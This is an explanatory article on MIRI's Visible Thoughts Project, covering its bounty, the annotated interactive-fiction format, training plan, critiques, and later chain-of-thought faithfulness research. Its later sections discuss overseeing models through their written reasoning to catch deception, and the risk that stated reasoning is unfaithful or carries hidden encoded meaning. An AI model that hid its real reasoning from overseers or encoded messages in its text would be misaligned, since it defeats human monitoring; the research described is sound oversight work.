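# MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project, 2021 to 2024

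## What MIRI announced in November 2021, and why

The Visible Thoughts Project aimed to get language models, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, to write out readable reasoning on the way to their output. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced it on its website on 29 November 2021. MIRI planned to train a model on long interactive stories that showed the narrator's thoughts alongside the story text. It set aside $200,000 for the first ten stories and another $1 million for anyone who could show a way of producing a hundred more. MIRI closed the project in May 2024.

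### MIRI in 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that getting such a system to share human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem, which the field now calls alignment. It took its present name in 2013. Its researchers then worked mainly on the mathematics behind alignment, and added more engineering-heavy projects in 2017.

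By the end of 2020 those newer projects were in trouble. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the work he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They had been looking for a basis for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of a network's internal numbers that developers use to train modern systems. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other groups' approaches, and they expected their own next steps to look little like the research popular elsewhere. MIRI (2024) dated the start of its retreat from alignment research to this period, when it began rethinking its strategy, a process that continued through 2021 and 2022.

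The Visible Thoughts Project came out of that rethink, eleven months after Soares's admission, and only partly fits the forecast. It relied on ordinary neural networks trained by gradient descent and was meant to test an assumption that many researchers outside MIRI shared.

MIRI had enough money to pay the bounty. According to its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous cryptocurrency investor had just given it $15.6 million, and Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had given $4.4 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the investor's gift in each year from 2021 to 2024. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page show net assets of $29.6 million at the end of 2021 and spending of $6.8 million that year. The full bounty was therefore about 4 percent of MIRI's net assets, or a little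 over a sixth of its spending for the year.

### Language models and AI Dungeon

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on a very large body of writing. It can then write by predicting one piece after another. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the best-known example when MIRI made its offer. Fine-tuning means training such a model further on a smaller, chosen dataset so that it learns a particular style or task. MIRI intended its stories to be such a dataset.

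The stories took their form from AI Dungeon, a game that the Utah startup Latitude launched in December 2019. In a tabletop role-playing game such as Dungeons & Dragons, a dungeon master (DM) invents the world, describes it to the players and decides what happens when they act. AI Dungeon used a language model as the DM. A player typed what their character did or said, and the software produced the next part of the adventure (Simonite, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*, 2021). Latitude first used GPT-2, fine-tuned on an archive of choose-your-own-adventure stories, and in 2020 began moving players to its successor, GPT-3. Latitude's Nick Walton said players could easily detect a "huge increase in quality" (*AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, Publishers Weekly, 2020), and the company charged $10 a month for the better version.

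By 2021 there was a popular product in which a model narrated a story tolerably well to a player, who could have their character do anything. Soares credited such systems with "modest success". MIRI was interested in the fact that nobody could tell how the model arrived at any given turn of the plot.

### The hypothesis

MIRI hypothesized that language models could be made "more understandable" by "training them to produce visible thoughts". It added that this might also make them more capable, though that was not the goal.

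"Visible" means visible to the people who build or operate the system, since the player sees only the story. The thoughts were to cover the sorts of things a human author has in mind while acting as DM, such as what has just happened in the world, what is about to happen, what the player is probably paying attention to, and where the tension in the plot lies. Writers would supply these thoughts at every step of a run. A run is one complete story, and a step is one exchange between the DM and the player.

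MIRI wanted visible thoughts to "play an active role in constructing the output", and said explicitly that it did not want a commentary explaining what had happened in the story. A commentator starts from finished text and looks for reasons that fit it. Several sets of reasons may fit equally well, and the choice between them doesn't affect the text.

The sample that MIRI published with the offer shows the difference. The player's character, a new student at a magical academy, hears a shout on the way to breakfast with a roommate named Lior. Before writing Lior's reply, the DM works out that the shout came from Morven, a hot-tempered Fire mage who has found a zombie and is about to attack it. The DM also notes that Lior recognises Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie, and so will worry about a fire. In the reply, Lior names Morven and hopes that the academy is not about to burn.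 If an operator changed one of those thoughts so that Lior did know about the zombie, Lior's next line should become a warning, unless the thoughts are only commentary and don't affect what the DM writes.

MIRI wanted to be able to make that kind of intervention. It also hoped that an untrained reader could use the thoughts to predict what would happen next in the story.

MIRI's wording was not always so careful. Its later guide for prospective authors described the idea as teaching a system like GPT-3 to tell a story and also to "tell us how that story was created". A good commentary would do that too. Even in the original announcement, Soares wrote of intermediates "producing explanations for their behavior". The stricter reading, in which the thoughts help cause the output, is the one with value for safety, because an operator who reads a plausible commentary learns nothing certain about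 what caused the output. The experiment had yet to show whether fine-tuning on human-written thoughts would produce thoughts of the stricter kind.

### Soares's case for the experiment

Soares wrote most of the reasoning in MIRI's announcement in the first person. He began by observing that many proposals for aligning advanced AI depend on humans being able to interpret the AI's thoughts in some form. He pointed to work by Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jan Leike, and to a survey in which the MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger compared eleven leading proposals. Some of these plans require inspectors to follow an AI's thinking well enough to catch early signs of deception. Others require the AI's thoughts to resemble human ones closely enough, piece by piece, for developers to train them against the thoughts of actual people.

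Soares had little hope for such plans, "for a variety of reasons" that he did not state. He and Yudkowsky still wanted to "rush ahead" and gather evidence on whether a modern system could be made to do its work through steps that a person can read. Soares saw this as a practical question. Almost nobody had data on it, and the data would be equally useful to people who doubted that such plans would work and those who believed in them.

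Interactive fiction looked like the best place to try, partly because English paragraphs were among the things that AI systems produced best in 2021. People also have some access to their own reasoning when they run a text adventure, which hardly anyone has when recognising a face. An unusually introspective author can write down why the next scene should contain a zombie.

This choice made the test easier to pass. Success would have shown that readable intermediates are possible where models are fluent and human reasoning is easy to record, but not whether the method carries over to, say, planning or engineering. Failure would seem more informative, since a method that fails in an easy domain is unlikely to work in a harder one. But failure could have another explanation, because MIRI already thought it plausible that GPT-3 would be "wholly unable" to use the data, in which case GPT-4 or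 some later system might manage.

Soares also warned that the people behind the proposals did not necessarily agree that the experiment would test anything they were unsure about, and he invited them to suggest changes that would make it a better test. Without their agreement, MIRI would have learned something from a bad result, but the result might not have changed anyone else's mind.

Circuits, a line of research led by Olah, tries to understand neural networks by looking directly at what happens inside them. MIRI instead proposed to treat the model as a black box and have it produce readable text on the way to its answer, by whatever internal means. Soares called this the "less ambitious task". He did not think it was the better approach, and repeated MIRI's long-standing view that Circuits-style work deserved "all possible dollars that can be productively spent on it". He presented visible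 thoughts as another direction in which progress might be possible. They are attractive because anyone who can read English can read them, but a researcher who never looks inside the network can check the link between thought and output only by editing the thoughts and seeing what changes.

### The search for people who could run projects

MIRI hoped to gain both a dataset and the capacity to carry out projects like this one. Soares called that capacity "the current limiting bottleneck on MIRI". But elsewhere in the announcement he called the lack of any plan that offered real hope a key bottleneck, and the shortage of people who could lead projects "an important secondary" one. The two statements are compatible if the first is about what kept MIRI from acting on the ideas it already had.

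Yudkowsky had a handful of such ideas. To pursue them all, MIRI needed people with executive skill who could grasp what was promising about an idea after relatively little conversation with him and develop it without constant correction. Soares compared this to finding good startup founders, except that these founders would also have to care about somebody else's idea. He told applicants that MIRI would likely offer a job to anyone who turned out to be good at this work.

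The offer reflects this aim. MIRI described the $1 million in a separate notice as payment for scaling the dataset up tenfold, and Soares said in the main announcement that MIRI intended to use the money to find someone who could assemble and coordinate a pool of writers. A lone author could earn a prize for a single run, but MIRI was most enthusiastic about somebody who could build an organisation.

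Yudkowsky had described the same gap almost three months earlier. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* is the edited transcript of a chat he held with anonymous invitees in early September 2021 about the prospects for surviving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He said he had "a few stupid ideas" to investigate in machine learning, but that they needed sizeable closed projects staffed by trustworthy people, and that nobody seemed able to run them. He wanted to build this capability immediately. He was so pessimistic that he expected success to require a "miracle", some favourable fact about the world that he had not foreseen, and he thought any group hoping to exploit one would need the capability already in place. Soares also used the word "miracle" in November when he explained why building capacity was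 worthwhile even without a good plan.

MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) looks back on the project and gives both aims about equal space. MIRI had considered the dataset a relatively promising idea, "albeit still a longshot". It had also meant the bounty to attract someone who could help it start more projects without much oversight from its leaders.

### From a private attempt to a public one

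MIRI had first tried to do all this quietly. Its research was then "nondisclosed-by-default", and Yudkowsky gave the general argument for secrecy in the September chat. He regarded the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up whenever they publish. He thought a quiet internal result used up the least, followed by a public demonstration, a paper, the code, and finally the release of a trained model, which used up the most.

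The same worry applied to annotated stories, though on a small scale. Soares found it plausible that training on them would make models more capable as well as easier to interpret. A model might keep the plot of a long story more coherent, sustain tension from scene to scene, and contradict itself less often about the state of the world. These gains might also spread beyond fiction, and he noted that they would have to if the method was ever to help align AGI. The project was therefore unlikely to be useful without also carrying some risk.

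MIRI's policy in such cases was to do the work only if the benefit to alignment outweighed the likely boost to capabilities, and to try it in-house before doing it in public. It made the private attempt in mid-2021. Soares said only that the work "was not proceeding fast enough", and did not disclose who took part or how much they wrote.

He gave that slowness as one of three reasons for opening the project to everyone. The second was that other groups were by then publishing related explorations and results, so MIRI's silence would protect less than it once might have. The third was that he judged the plausible gains in capability to be "relatively modest". He gave no estimate of those gains, and the judgement is in slight tension with his hope that the method might generalise. The case for going public depended more on the other two reasons and on the search for executives, since MIRI could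 hardly find people it did not already know by working in private.

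## How an annotated run had to be written

Because MIRI opened the project to everyone, it had to explain to strangers exactly what it wanted them to write. It published a short worked example and a longer sample with the announcement, and later an illustrated guide for authors. An FAQ for the rarer cases followed in December 2021. In January 2022, MIRI's Rob Bensinger announced an updated version in a comment under *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement* (2021) by So8res, Soares's own copy of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum.

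MIRI accepted science fiction, fantasy or everyday settings, in any tone, and any plot, whether gripping or very simple. But the world had to respond coherently to what the characters did, and the run had to include the DM's written reasoning.

### The six parts of a step

Each step had six parts in a fixed order. The DM wrote five and the player wrote one, though a single author could write both roles.

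Pre-prompt thoughts come first and make up the bulk of a run. In them, the DM collects whatever the next piece of story needs, such as context, constraints and possible directions. At the start of MIRI's magical academy example, the DM notes that the main plot is a zombie attack on the school and that the quest will be of medium length. The DM then reasons that the opening can run longer than usual, because the player needs some backstory, and that it should tell the player who they are and include the first surprising sign of the attack.

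The prompt is the text that the player reads, in the second person and the present tense. The example's first prompt is 62 words long and leads up to the shout on the way to breakfast with Lior, the roommate. The player also learns from it that this is their first day of classes and that they arrived too late last night for the tour. The first day of classes comes from the thought that the player must learn who they are, and the shout is the surprising sign. The DM made up the roommate and the tour, which no earlier thought mentions, while writing the prompt. MIRI allowed this, telling authors in its guide to show the pieces that the DM needs for a clear and interesting prompt, without justifying every detail.

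Post-prompt thoughts are mainly for writing down details of this kind that may matter later, and authors could often leave them empty. In the academy, the DM records that Prota missed the tour and doesn't know the way around, and that the roommate is male and called Lior. (The DM calls the protagonist "Prota" in every run, whatever the character's name in the story.) The DM also notes that other people in the dining hall will have heard the shout.

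The action is what the player types, usually 2 to 20 words. Here the player asks what that was, without saying whom they are asking.

Post-action thoughts fill that sort of gap. Here, the DM decides that Prota is talking to Lior. Authors could also leave this part empty when the player's meaning was obvious. In a harder example from MIRI's guide, a player whose character is near a forest types only "get closer". The DM has to work out who is getting closer to what, and decides that the protagonist is approaching the trees. For reasons of both character and story, the DM also decides that the protagonist does so cautiously, though the player never said so. Misspelled and impossible actions require the same kind of thinking.

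The outcome restates the action as part of the narrative. The player's question becomes a line in which "you" ask Lior the question. The line adds only Lior's name, which comes from the post-action thought. The term "outcome" is a little misleading, because nothing has happened yet as a result of the action, and Lior answers only in the next step's prompt.

The DM invented the missed tour in passing, but in the next step uses it to explain how Lior can answer a question. Lior knew the way to the dining hall, the DM reasons, so he must have arrived earlier and taken the tour himself. He will therefore have met other students, and can recognise the shout as Morven's. The DM writes about 170 words of thoughts before Lior's 26-word reply, then leaves the post-prompt thoughts empty.

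### The marks

MIRI also asked authors to mark their thoughts by kind. The two main kinds were Watsonian, meaning reasoning inside the logic of the fictional world, and Doylist, meaning reasoning about the story as a story or about the real player. The names come from Watson, who narrates the Sherlock Holmes stories, and Arthur Conan Doyle, who wrote them. If a reader asked why Holmes and Watson ran into a thief in an alley, Watson would say the thief was on his way back from the pub, while Doyle would say the characters were stuck and needed a new clue.

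| Kind of thought | Mark in 2021 | Mark in the later guide | Example from the academy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watsonian | Plain text | Purple | Lior has no idea that there is a zombie |
| Doylist | Parentheses | Red | The shout is there to introduce the premise |
| Fact to remember | Square brackets | Underlining | The roommate is called Lior |
| Noticing that the story is stuck | Braces | Braces, with details in the FAQ | None |

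Authors could combine the marks. The note about the quest's medium length has both square brackets and parentheses because it is something to remember about the story rather than the world. The later system makes such combinations easier to read, since colour shows the kind of thought and underlining marks what the DM should keep in mind. But a language model trains on plain characters, so somebody would have had to convert the colours back into symbols.

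Braces were optional, but MIRI wanted some examples of a DM who sees no obvious way forward, or has run out of ideas, and backs up to rethink where the story is going. Finished fiction almost never contains this kind of thinking, so a model could hardly learn it from ordinary novels.

### How much writing a run required

MIRI put the average step at about 250 words of thoughts, 50 of prompt and 2 to 20 of action. Without the outcome, that totals 302 to 320 words, which MIRI rounded to 300. Thoughts make up about four-fifths of the text. A run of 1,000 steps is 300,000 words, or about 600 single-spaced pages, and 100 runs total 30 million words.

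MIRI guessed that one run would take a skilled author two months. At 21 working days a month, the author would need to write about 7,100 words a day, or three complete steps an hour for eight hours. This seems fast for someone who must also observe their own reasoning, although MIRI hoped that authors would write the thoughts more or less as a stream of consciousness once they were used to the format. One would-be author who tried a variant of the format averaged only 185 words a step.

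MIRI's total of 20 author-years is somewhat higher than its other figures imply. At two months each, 100 runs take 200 months, or 16.7 years. Adding the first ten prize runs gives 18.3 years. For 100 runs to take 20 years, each run would have to take 2.4 months, or an author would have to work only ten months of the year. MIRI presented these figures as rough guesses, and the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the two-month estimate.

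### The sample run

The longer sample that MIRI linked in its announcement has 30 pages and 12,267 words, or about forty steps of average length. Yudkowsky and a co-author took turns writing the parts of a repeating cycle of action, thought and prompt, so neither wrote both a thought and the prompt that came out of it. He would write an action, she would write the thought that followed, and he would write the prompt. They then swapped parts for the next cycle.

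When Yudkowsky and his co-author wrote a run, whoever wrote the prompt had only the written thoughts to work from, so they noticed immediately when the thoughts left too much open. An author working alone can keep part of the reasoning in their head, write a prompt that depends on it, and never notice that the written thoughts would not have led there. The two-person method in effect tested, on a small scale and with people, whether the thoughts were sufficient to produce the story.

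MIRI did not ask the same of other authors. Its guide let one person write everything. Where it mentioned two writers, one played the DM and the other the player, so the same person still wrote both the thoughts and the prompt.

### Long runs or short ones

The most detailed objection was to the length of the runs. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research collective that builds open language models, raised it on LessWrong, a forum where Soares had also posted the announcement. Models could then read only 2,048 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) at a time, which is roughly 1,500 words, or five steps out of a thousand. Biderman also expected a model to learn more from many varied short scripts than from a few long ones, because models readily overfit, memorising their training examples instead of learning the general pattern. MIRI could ask for ten stories of 100 steps, or a hundred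 stories of 10, in place of each thousand-step run.

Short pieces would also be easier to commission. Many more people can write 60 pages than 600, and they can all work at once. If one gives up halfway, the project loses 30 pages instead of 300.

The project replied that long stories are easier to write per step, just as novels are said to be easier per page than short stories. A 100-step story about a zombie attack on a magical academy, for example, would probably seem to stop just as the quest got going. To avoid this, the writer would need a plot that progresses far enough within 100 steps whatever the player does, whereas someone writing a long run can pick a premise and improvise. The would-be author with the 185-word steps agreed that 100 steps are too few for a story and suggested a minimum of 250 to 300.

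Biderman was not persuaded, but the practical disagreement soon shrank. The project said it would be delighted to receive complete shorter runs, which would prove its worry wrong, and would pay for them in proportion. Biderman replied that this had been the main purpose of the objection. MIRI had already said it might test with fewer or shorter runs first, and its guide later asked for "a few hundred to a thousand" steps.

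Biderman was right about the training for the models of 2021. MIRI planned to give the model only the most recent part of the story, so a fact that the DM put in square brackets at step 3 would have been out of view by step 10 unless software carried it forward. The brackets would have made such facts easy to collect, but the announcement doesn't describe a procedure for collecting them. The best argument for long runs was that MIRI also intended them for future systems. It hoped that a model might learn to keep a plot coherent over hundreds of steps, which it could not learn from ten-step stories, however many there were.

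### Annotating stories that already existed

Several people on LessWrong suggested saving work by starting from finished text. They said MIRI could pay people to add commentary to published books, or pay fan-fiction authors to annotate their own stories. Other suggestions were interactive fiction, chess games annotated by the players, and videos of people talking while they play a computer game.

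Someone who had tried post-hoc annotation, which means writing the thoughts after the text they are supposed to explain, replied that it was much harder than thinking one's own thoughts, writing them down and then writing the resulting prompt. Most of the work is in the thoughts, so a ready-made prompt saves little and makes that work harder. MIRI's figures support this, since the prompt accounts for only about 50 of the 300 words in a step. The objection doesn't apply to the game videos, because the players speak while deciding what to do, but the videos record a player's thinking and MIRI wanted a narrator's.

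Thoughts written after the fact might also amount to the commentary that MIRI had said it did not want. One commenter pointed out that even if readers could not tell them from an author's real thoughts, that would show only that the difference is not obvious to people. Another proposed that MIRI measure the difference by hiding the thoughts in a finished run, having a second team invent replacements, and rewarding that team whenever judges took the invented thoughts for the originals.

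The format could not by itself prevent authors from writing the thoughts after the prompt, and a finished step does not show which came first. The would-be author with the 185-word steps thought of some plot details only while writing the prompt, and so added a section of "logic" after it to explain them. From talk on the project's Discord server, this person also got the impression that other writers were filling in their thoughts afterwards. That evidence is thin, but the temptation is easy to understand, since an author who has just had a good idea for a scene will want to write it. Taking turns, as Yudkowsky and his co-author did, removes most of the temptation but requires two skilled people for every run.

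### Whether the format distorted the thinking

Another worry was that even an honest author would not think in the way the format required. One experienced DM wrote that thoughts at the gaming table are often not in words, and certainly not in bulleted lists with brackets. Choosing the right bracket interrupted the writing and was itself a thought that the author did not record. The DM suggested that MIRI might do better to drop the brackets, collect 50% more text, and let the model infer the kind of each thought. The brackets would still be useful if researchers later wanted to intervene on only one kind.

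Another commenter doubted that game masters think the same amount at every step. They plan a great deal beforehand, think little during many exchanges and think hard at a few critical moments. A recording of somebody thinking aloud would capture this better than a form to fill in at every step. MIRI's 250 words was an average, so authors could vary the length, but a fixed sequence of boxes encourages people to put something in each.

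The would-be author gave the DM a different answer, arguing that "the actual thoughts of a DM" was the wrong description of what MIRI wanted, because the examples MIRI approved of seemed to consist mostly of spelled-out common sense that language models of the time lacked. The academy example partly supports this. Few human authors would need to tell themselves that Lior is male, or that other people in a room will also have heard a loud shout, but a model in 2021 could easily lose track of both. So the thoughts were partly a record of how a person invents a story and partly a list of things a machine was likely to get wrong. The second kind of thought could well make a model's stories more consistent, but it is weaker evidence of how people reason when they write.

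The longer sample also contained deliberate mistakes. In several places the DM writes nonsense of a kind familiar to AI Dungeon players, and the player types a special command, "Yo be real", and explains what was wrong. This was presumably meant to teach a model to accept correction, which it can't learn from a DM who never errs. The DM who had criticised the brackets objected that a neural network learns every recurring feature of its training data, so it would also learn to make the mistakes. This critic proposed that the DM should write a sensible prompt, the player should use the command anyway, and the DM should obey by trying something else.

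That would avoid training on nonsense, but it would teach the model to give way to a player who is wrong. Developers could instead show the model the faulty passage as context and train it only on the correction. MIRI left the command out of its later guide for authors.

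## How the data would train a model, and whether its thoughts would show its reasoning

MIRI planned to retrain a large existing model on the runs once it had them. It named GPT-3 and Google's T5 as candidates, and guessed that a model much weaker than GPT-3 would benefit little from the thoughts. MIRI described the training plan in one sentence of the announcement, calling it an "initial idea".

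### Two predictions at every step

The retrained model would have two modes. In thought mode, it would use the recent history of the run to predict the DM's next thought. In prompt mode, it would use the same history plus that thought to predict the story text that the player sees next. Training in both modes would minimise log loss, a standard penalty that grows as the model gives the author's actual words a lower probability.

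Let Hₜ be the recent history at step t, Tₜ the thoughts that the author wrote there, and Xₜ the prompt that followed. Training would then minimise two sums:

Thought loss = −Σₜ log p(Tₜ | Hₜ)

Prompt loss = −Σₜ log q(Xₜ | Hₜ, Tₜ)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the thought mode and the prompt mode assign, the vertical bar means "given", and Σₜ sums over the steps in the dataset. The log probability of a whole thought is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

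In the magical academy example, the history at the second step contains the opening scene, the DM's notes on it, and the player's question to Lior about the shout. The thought mode has to predict that the shout comes from a Fire mage called Morven. The name can't be inferred from the history, so the loss on it will be high however good the model is. Over many runs, though, the thought mode can learn that when something unexplained happens, a DM decides who caused it and works out what each character knows.

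The prompt mode then has to predict Lior's reply, which names Morven. Using the thoughts, it might give the name a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.7 in natural logarithms. A prompt mode that ignored the thoughts would have to guess the name, and if it gave the name a probability of one in ten thousand, its loss would be 9.2.

Training rewards the prompt mode for using the thoughts only where they contain information that the history doesn't. On average, using them can reduce its prediction loss by at most the conditional mutual information, I(X; T | H), which is the information the thoughts give about the prompt beyond what the history gives. The note that Lior is male doesn't reduce the loss, because the opening scene already calls him "he", so the prompt mode could ignore the note.

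### What MIRI would have counted as success

MIRI mainly wanted some access to how the model worked. An untrained observer who read the thoughts should be able to predict what would happen next in the story and occasionally answer questions about why something had happened. An operator who disliked the story should be able to edit the thoughts to change the story "in a controllable way".

The announcement sets no numerical threshold for either test. Readers can often guess the next turn of a plot from the story alone, so the prediction test would also need to measure how much better they guess after reading the thoughts. Even a large improvement would not prove that the thoughts shape the story, because thoughts that predicted the story without influencing it would also improve readers' guesses.

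Editing the thoughts is the stricter test, because if they only predicted the story, changing them would not change it. But almost any change to a language model's input changes its output somewhat. To show that editing the thoughts gives control over the story, the operator would have to say beforehand what an edit should do, then check that it did that and changed nothing else in the story.

### Whether the thoughts would reveal anything

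The main objection on LessWrong was that the model could predict the thoughts and the story by unrelated mechanisms, in which case the thoughts would give no information about how it produced the story. GPT-3 was bad at common-sense reasoning but could repeat common-sense remarks from its training data, and another commenter worried that readers might mistake those remarks for the calculations behind the output.

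One reply was that the order matters because the model writes each thought first and then writes the story in light of it. The other was that operators could intervene on the thoughts, and that MIRI meant to train the model so that its thoughts actually corresponded to its calculations.

The reply about order is only a partial answer, because producing the thoughts first lets them influence the prompt but doesn't ensure that they do. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made the same point about models that reason before they answer. MIRI's prompt mode would receive the recent history as well as the thoughts, so it could continue the story without using the thoughts wherever the history was enough.

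Intervention is the better reply because it would expose this problem. Lior's line would stay the same even after an operator edited what he knows about the zombie. Even if the line changed, the thoughts might not contain everything that mattered, because the prompt mode might also follow some pattern in the history that no thought mentions. Neither loss directly rewards a match between the thoughts and the model's internal calculations. The only pressure toward a match comes from the reduction in prompt loss.

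Splitting the work between two modes lets an operator read everything that the thought mode contributes to the story, because only text passes from it to the prompt mode. But each mode would still be a black box. The text does not show why the thought mode chose Morven rather than, say, a teacher, or how the prompt mode turned the thoughts into Lior's reply.

The commenter who raised the main objection compared the project with Ought, a nonprofit that wanted models to solve problems by breaking them into smaller ones. In Ought's approach, models solve each part without seeing the larger context, and the final answer depends on the answers to the parts, which makes the reasoning hard to bypass. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) later supported this idea. It found that corrupting a model's reasoning changed the final answer much more often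 when the reasoning consisted of answers to subquestions than when it was an ordinary chain of thought (intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer). MIRI could have hidden the history from the prompt mode in the same way, but then the thoughts would have had to include every name, mood and detail that the next paragraph needed.

People also compared the project with Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. ELK is the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out about the world when people cannot check the report themselves. ARC wanted a solution for the worst case, in which the AI understands the world in a far more sophisticated and perhaps wholly alien way. In one discussion of ELK, a participant described visible thoughts as an attempt to make that case less likely by developing AI that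 thinks more like people do. The participant also understood MIRI to doubt that the worst case could be solved at all.

This comparison makes MIRI's plan look a little better than it is. Training on human thoughts would certainly make the model's text resemble human thinking, but it might not make the model's internal calculations resemble it. This is much the same uncertainty as the one about unrelated mechanisms.

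### How much data it would take

The best evidence on whether 30 million words would be enough came from a LessWrong commenter who had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), on Tumblr posts. The commenter had compared the full dataset with smaller samples, including a quarter-size sample about as large as MIRI's planned dataset. The loss on posts held back from training was still falling at the full size, and the model still sometimes made mistakes with Tumblr slang or the structure of a conversation.

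In this commenter's experience, a model picks up the gist of a new task from little data but may need several orders of magnitude more before it stops improving. In between, it tends to fail at random some percentage of the time rather than consistently failing at one part of the task. MIRI's dataset would therefore probably have been enough to get recognisable thoughts, but not reliable ones. That would have complicated the editing test. If an edit to the thoughts had no effect, the model might be ignoring its thoughts or might just have made a random error, and researchers would have needed many repeated edits to tell which.

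Another commenter said that the benefits of fine-tuning typically grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. By that rule, going from ten runs to a hundred would improve a model about as much as going from one run to ten. A small pilot could have given MIRI a fair idea of how much the full dataset would help.

### Written reasoning without the dataset

Before MIRI made its offer, players of AI Dungeon had found a cheaper way to get written reasoning. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, an online essay on the technique, these players and other early users of GPT-3 discovered in July 2020 that the model got most simple multiplication problems wrong but could often solve them inside a story, when the player set up a dialogue in which a character worked one step at a time.

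The essay explains the difficulty with a simple formula. If a model gets each of a calculation's n steps right with probability P, it gets the whole calculation right with probability Pⁿ. A five-step calculation succeeds about 59 percent of the time when P is 90 percent, and about 95 percent of the time when P is 99 percent. Writing the steps out makes each one easier, so a modest gain per step becomes a large gain overall.

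MIRI had cited other people's "related explorations and results" as a reason for going public, without naming any in its text. It may have meant EleutherAI's experiments on factored cognition, the approach that Ought favoured. EleutherAI gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic problems with ten worked examples. On the simplest problems, the model was right 66.35 percent of the time when it wrote out the steps and 15.40 percent when it answered directly. Padding the direct version with blank tokens, to allow the same amount of computation, did not help, and accuracy was 13.90 percent.

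The method failed on harder word problems, where GPT-3 did little better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the worked solutions in that dataset skip too many steps, so the model must make large leaps within a single pass. A DM's thoughts could also skip too many steps, which is one argument for spelling out common sense as MIRI's examples do.

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) came closest to MIRI's training method and appeared on 30 November, the day after MIRI's announcement. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models to write intermediate calculations in a "scratchpad" before the answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 examples evaluated 50.7 percent of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 31.8 percent without one.

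When a model of about 137 billion parameters was trained on only 374 programming problems to predict the results of real Python programs, the version that wrote out intermediate steps in a scratchpad got 5 percent right, while the version that answered directly got 10 percent. Training on intermediate steps can therefore make a model worse when there is too little data, which was a real risk for MIRI's first ten runs.

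In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which used no fine-tuning. They put eight worked examples in the model's input, each with its reasoning written out. In the paper's final version, Google's largest PaLM model solves 56.9 percent of a set of school math problems this way, compared with 17.9 percent when the examples contain only answers. The researchers pointed out that large sets of high-quality reasoning are costly to create. A commenter posted the paper in the LessWrong thread about MIRI's bounty.

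Wei and colleagues also tested whether it matters if the reasoning comes before or after the answer. LaMDA, another Google model, solved 14.3 percent of the same problems when it reasoned first, 6.5 percent when it gave only an answer, and 6.1 percent when it answered first and then reasoned. This supports the reply that a thought written beforehand can help a model reach an answer in a way that a later explanation can't. Their results also support MIRI's guess about model size, since written reasoning made most models under 10 billion parameters perform worse.

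With almost no data, this work achieved much of what MIRI had hoped for, but only on problems with one right answer. It did not show whether a model's notes on plot and character would control the story it wrote. Wei and colleagues called interpretability "just a side effect" of the work.

Tamera Lanham proposed in August 2022 that developers have a model reason in text and use that text to oversee it, looking for deception or plans to gain power. Lanham said researchers would need to be able to test whether the reasoning is authentic, build models that pass the tests, and then oversee what those models write. One critic replied that testing authenticity might be as hard as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Another warned that training a model to reach correct conclusions encourages it to pack more meaning into its words than people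 do, so that their meaning drifts away from ordinary English.

### Editing the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran the kind of test that MIRI had planned for stories, but used multiple-choice questions instead. They took a 175-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant, and sampled its reasoning 100 times for each question in eight sets of questions. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a version containing a mistake, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed.

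The scores below summarise how often the answer changed across all the places where the researchers cut or altered the reasoning. A score of zero would mean the answer never changed.

| Type of question | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
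| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time in algebra, but it hardly mattered in easy science. Lanham and colleagues also found that replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, and that rewording it hardly lowered accuracy. The benefit therefore seems to come from the content of the reasoning, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the phrasing.

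The researchers suspected that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer without it. In line with this, reasoning more often changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model than those of the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight sets.

This raises a problem for MIRI's choice of interactive fiction. Soares picked it partly because models were already fluent in English prose, but a fluent model can write a plausible next paragraph without any thoughts. On text completion, the closest of these tasks to storytelling, models relied fairly weakly on their reasoning, and reasoning even lowered their accuracy. But a story can continue in thousands of acceptable ways, and the thoughts may be the only record of which one the DM chose, as with Morven's name. Lanham and colleagues also thought that models trained only to predict text might depend more on what they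 had written than models trained on human approval. MIRI's model would have been trained only to predict text.

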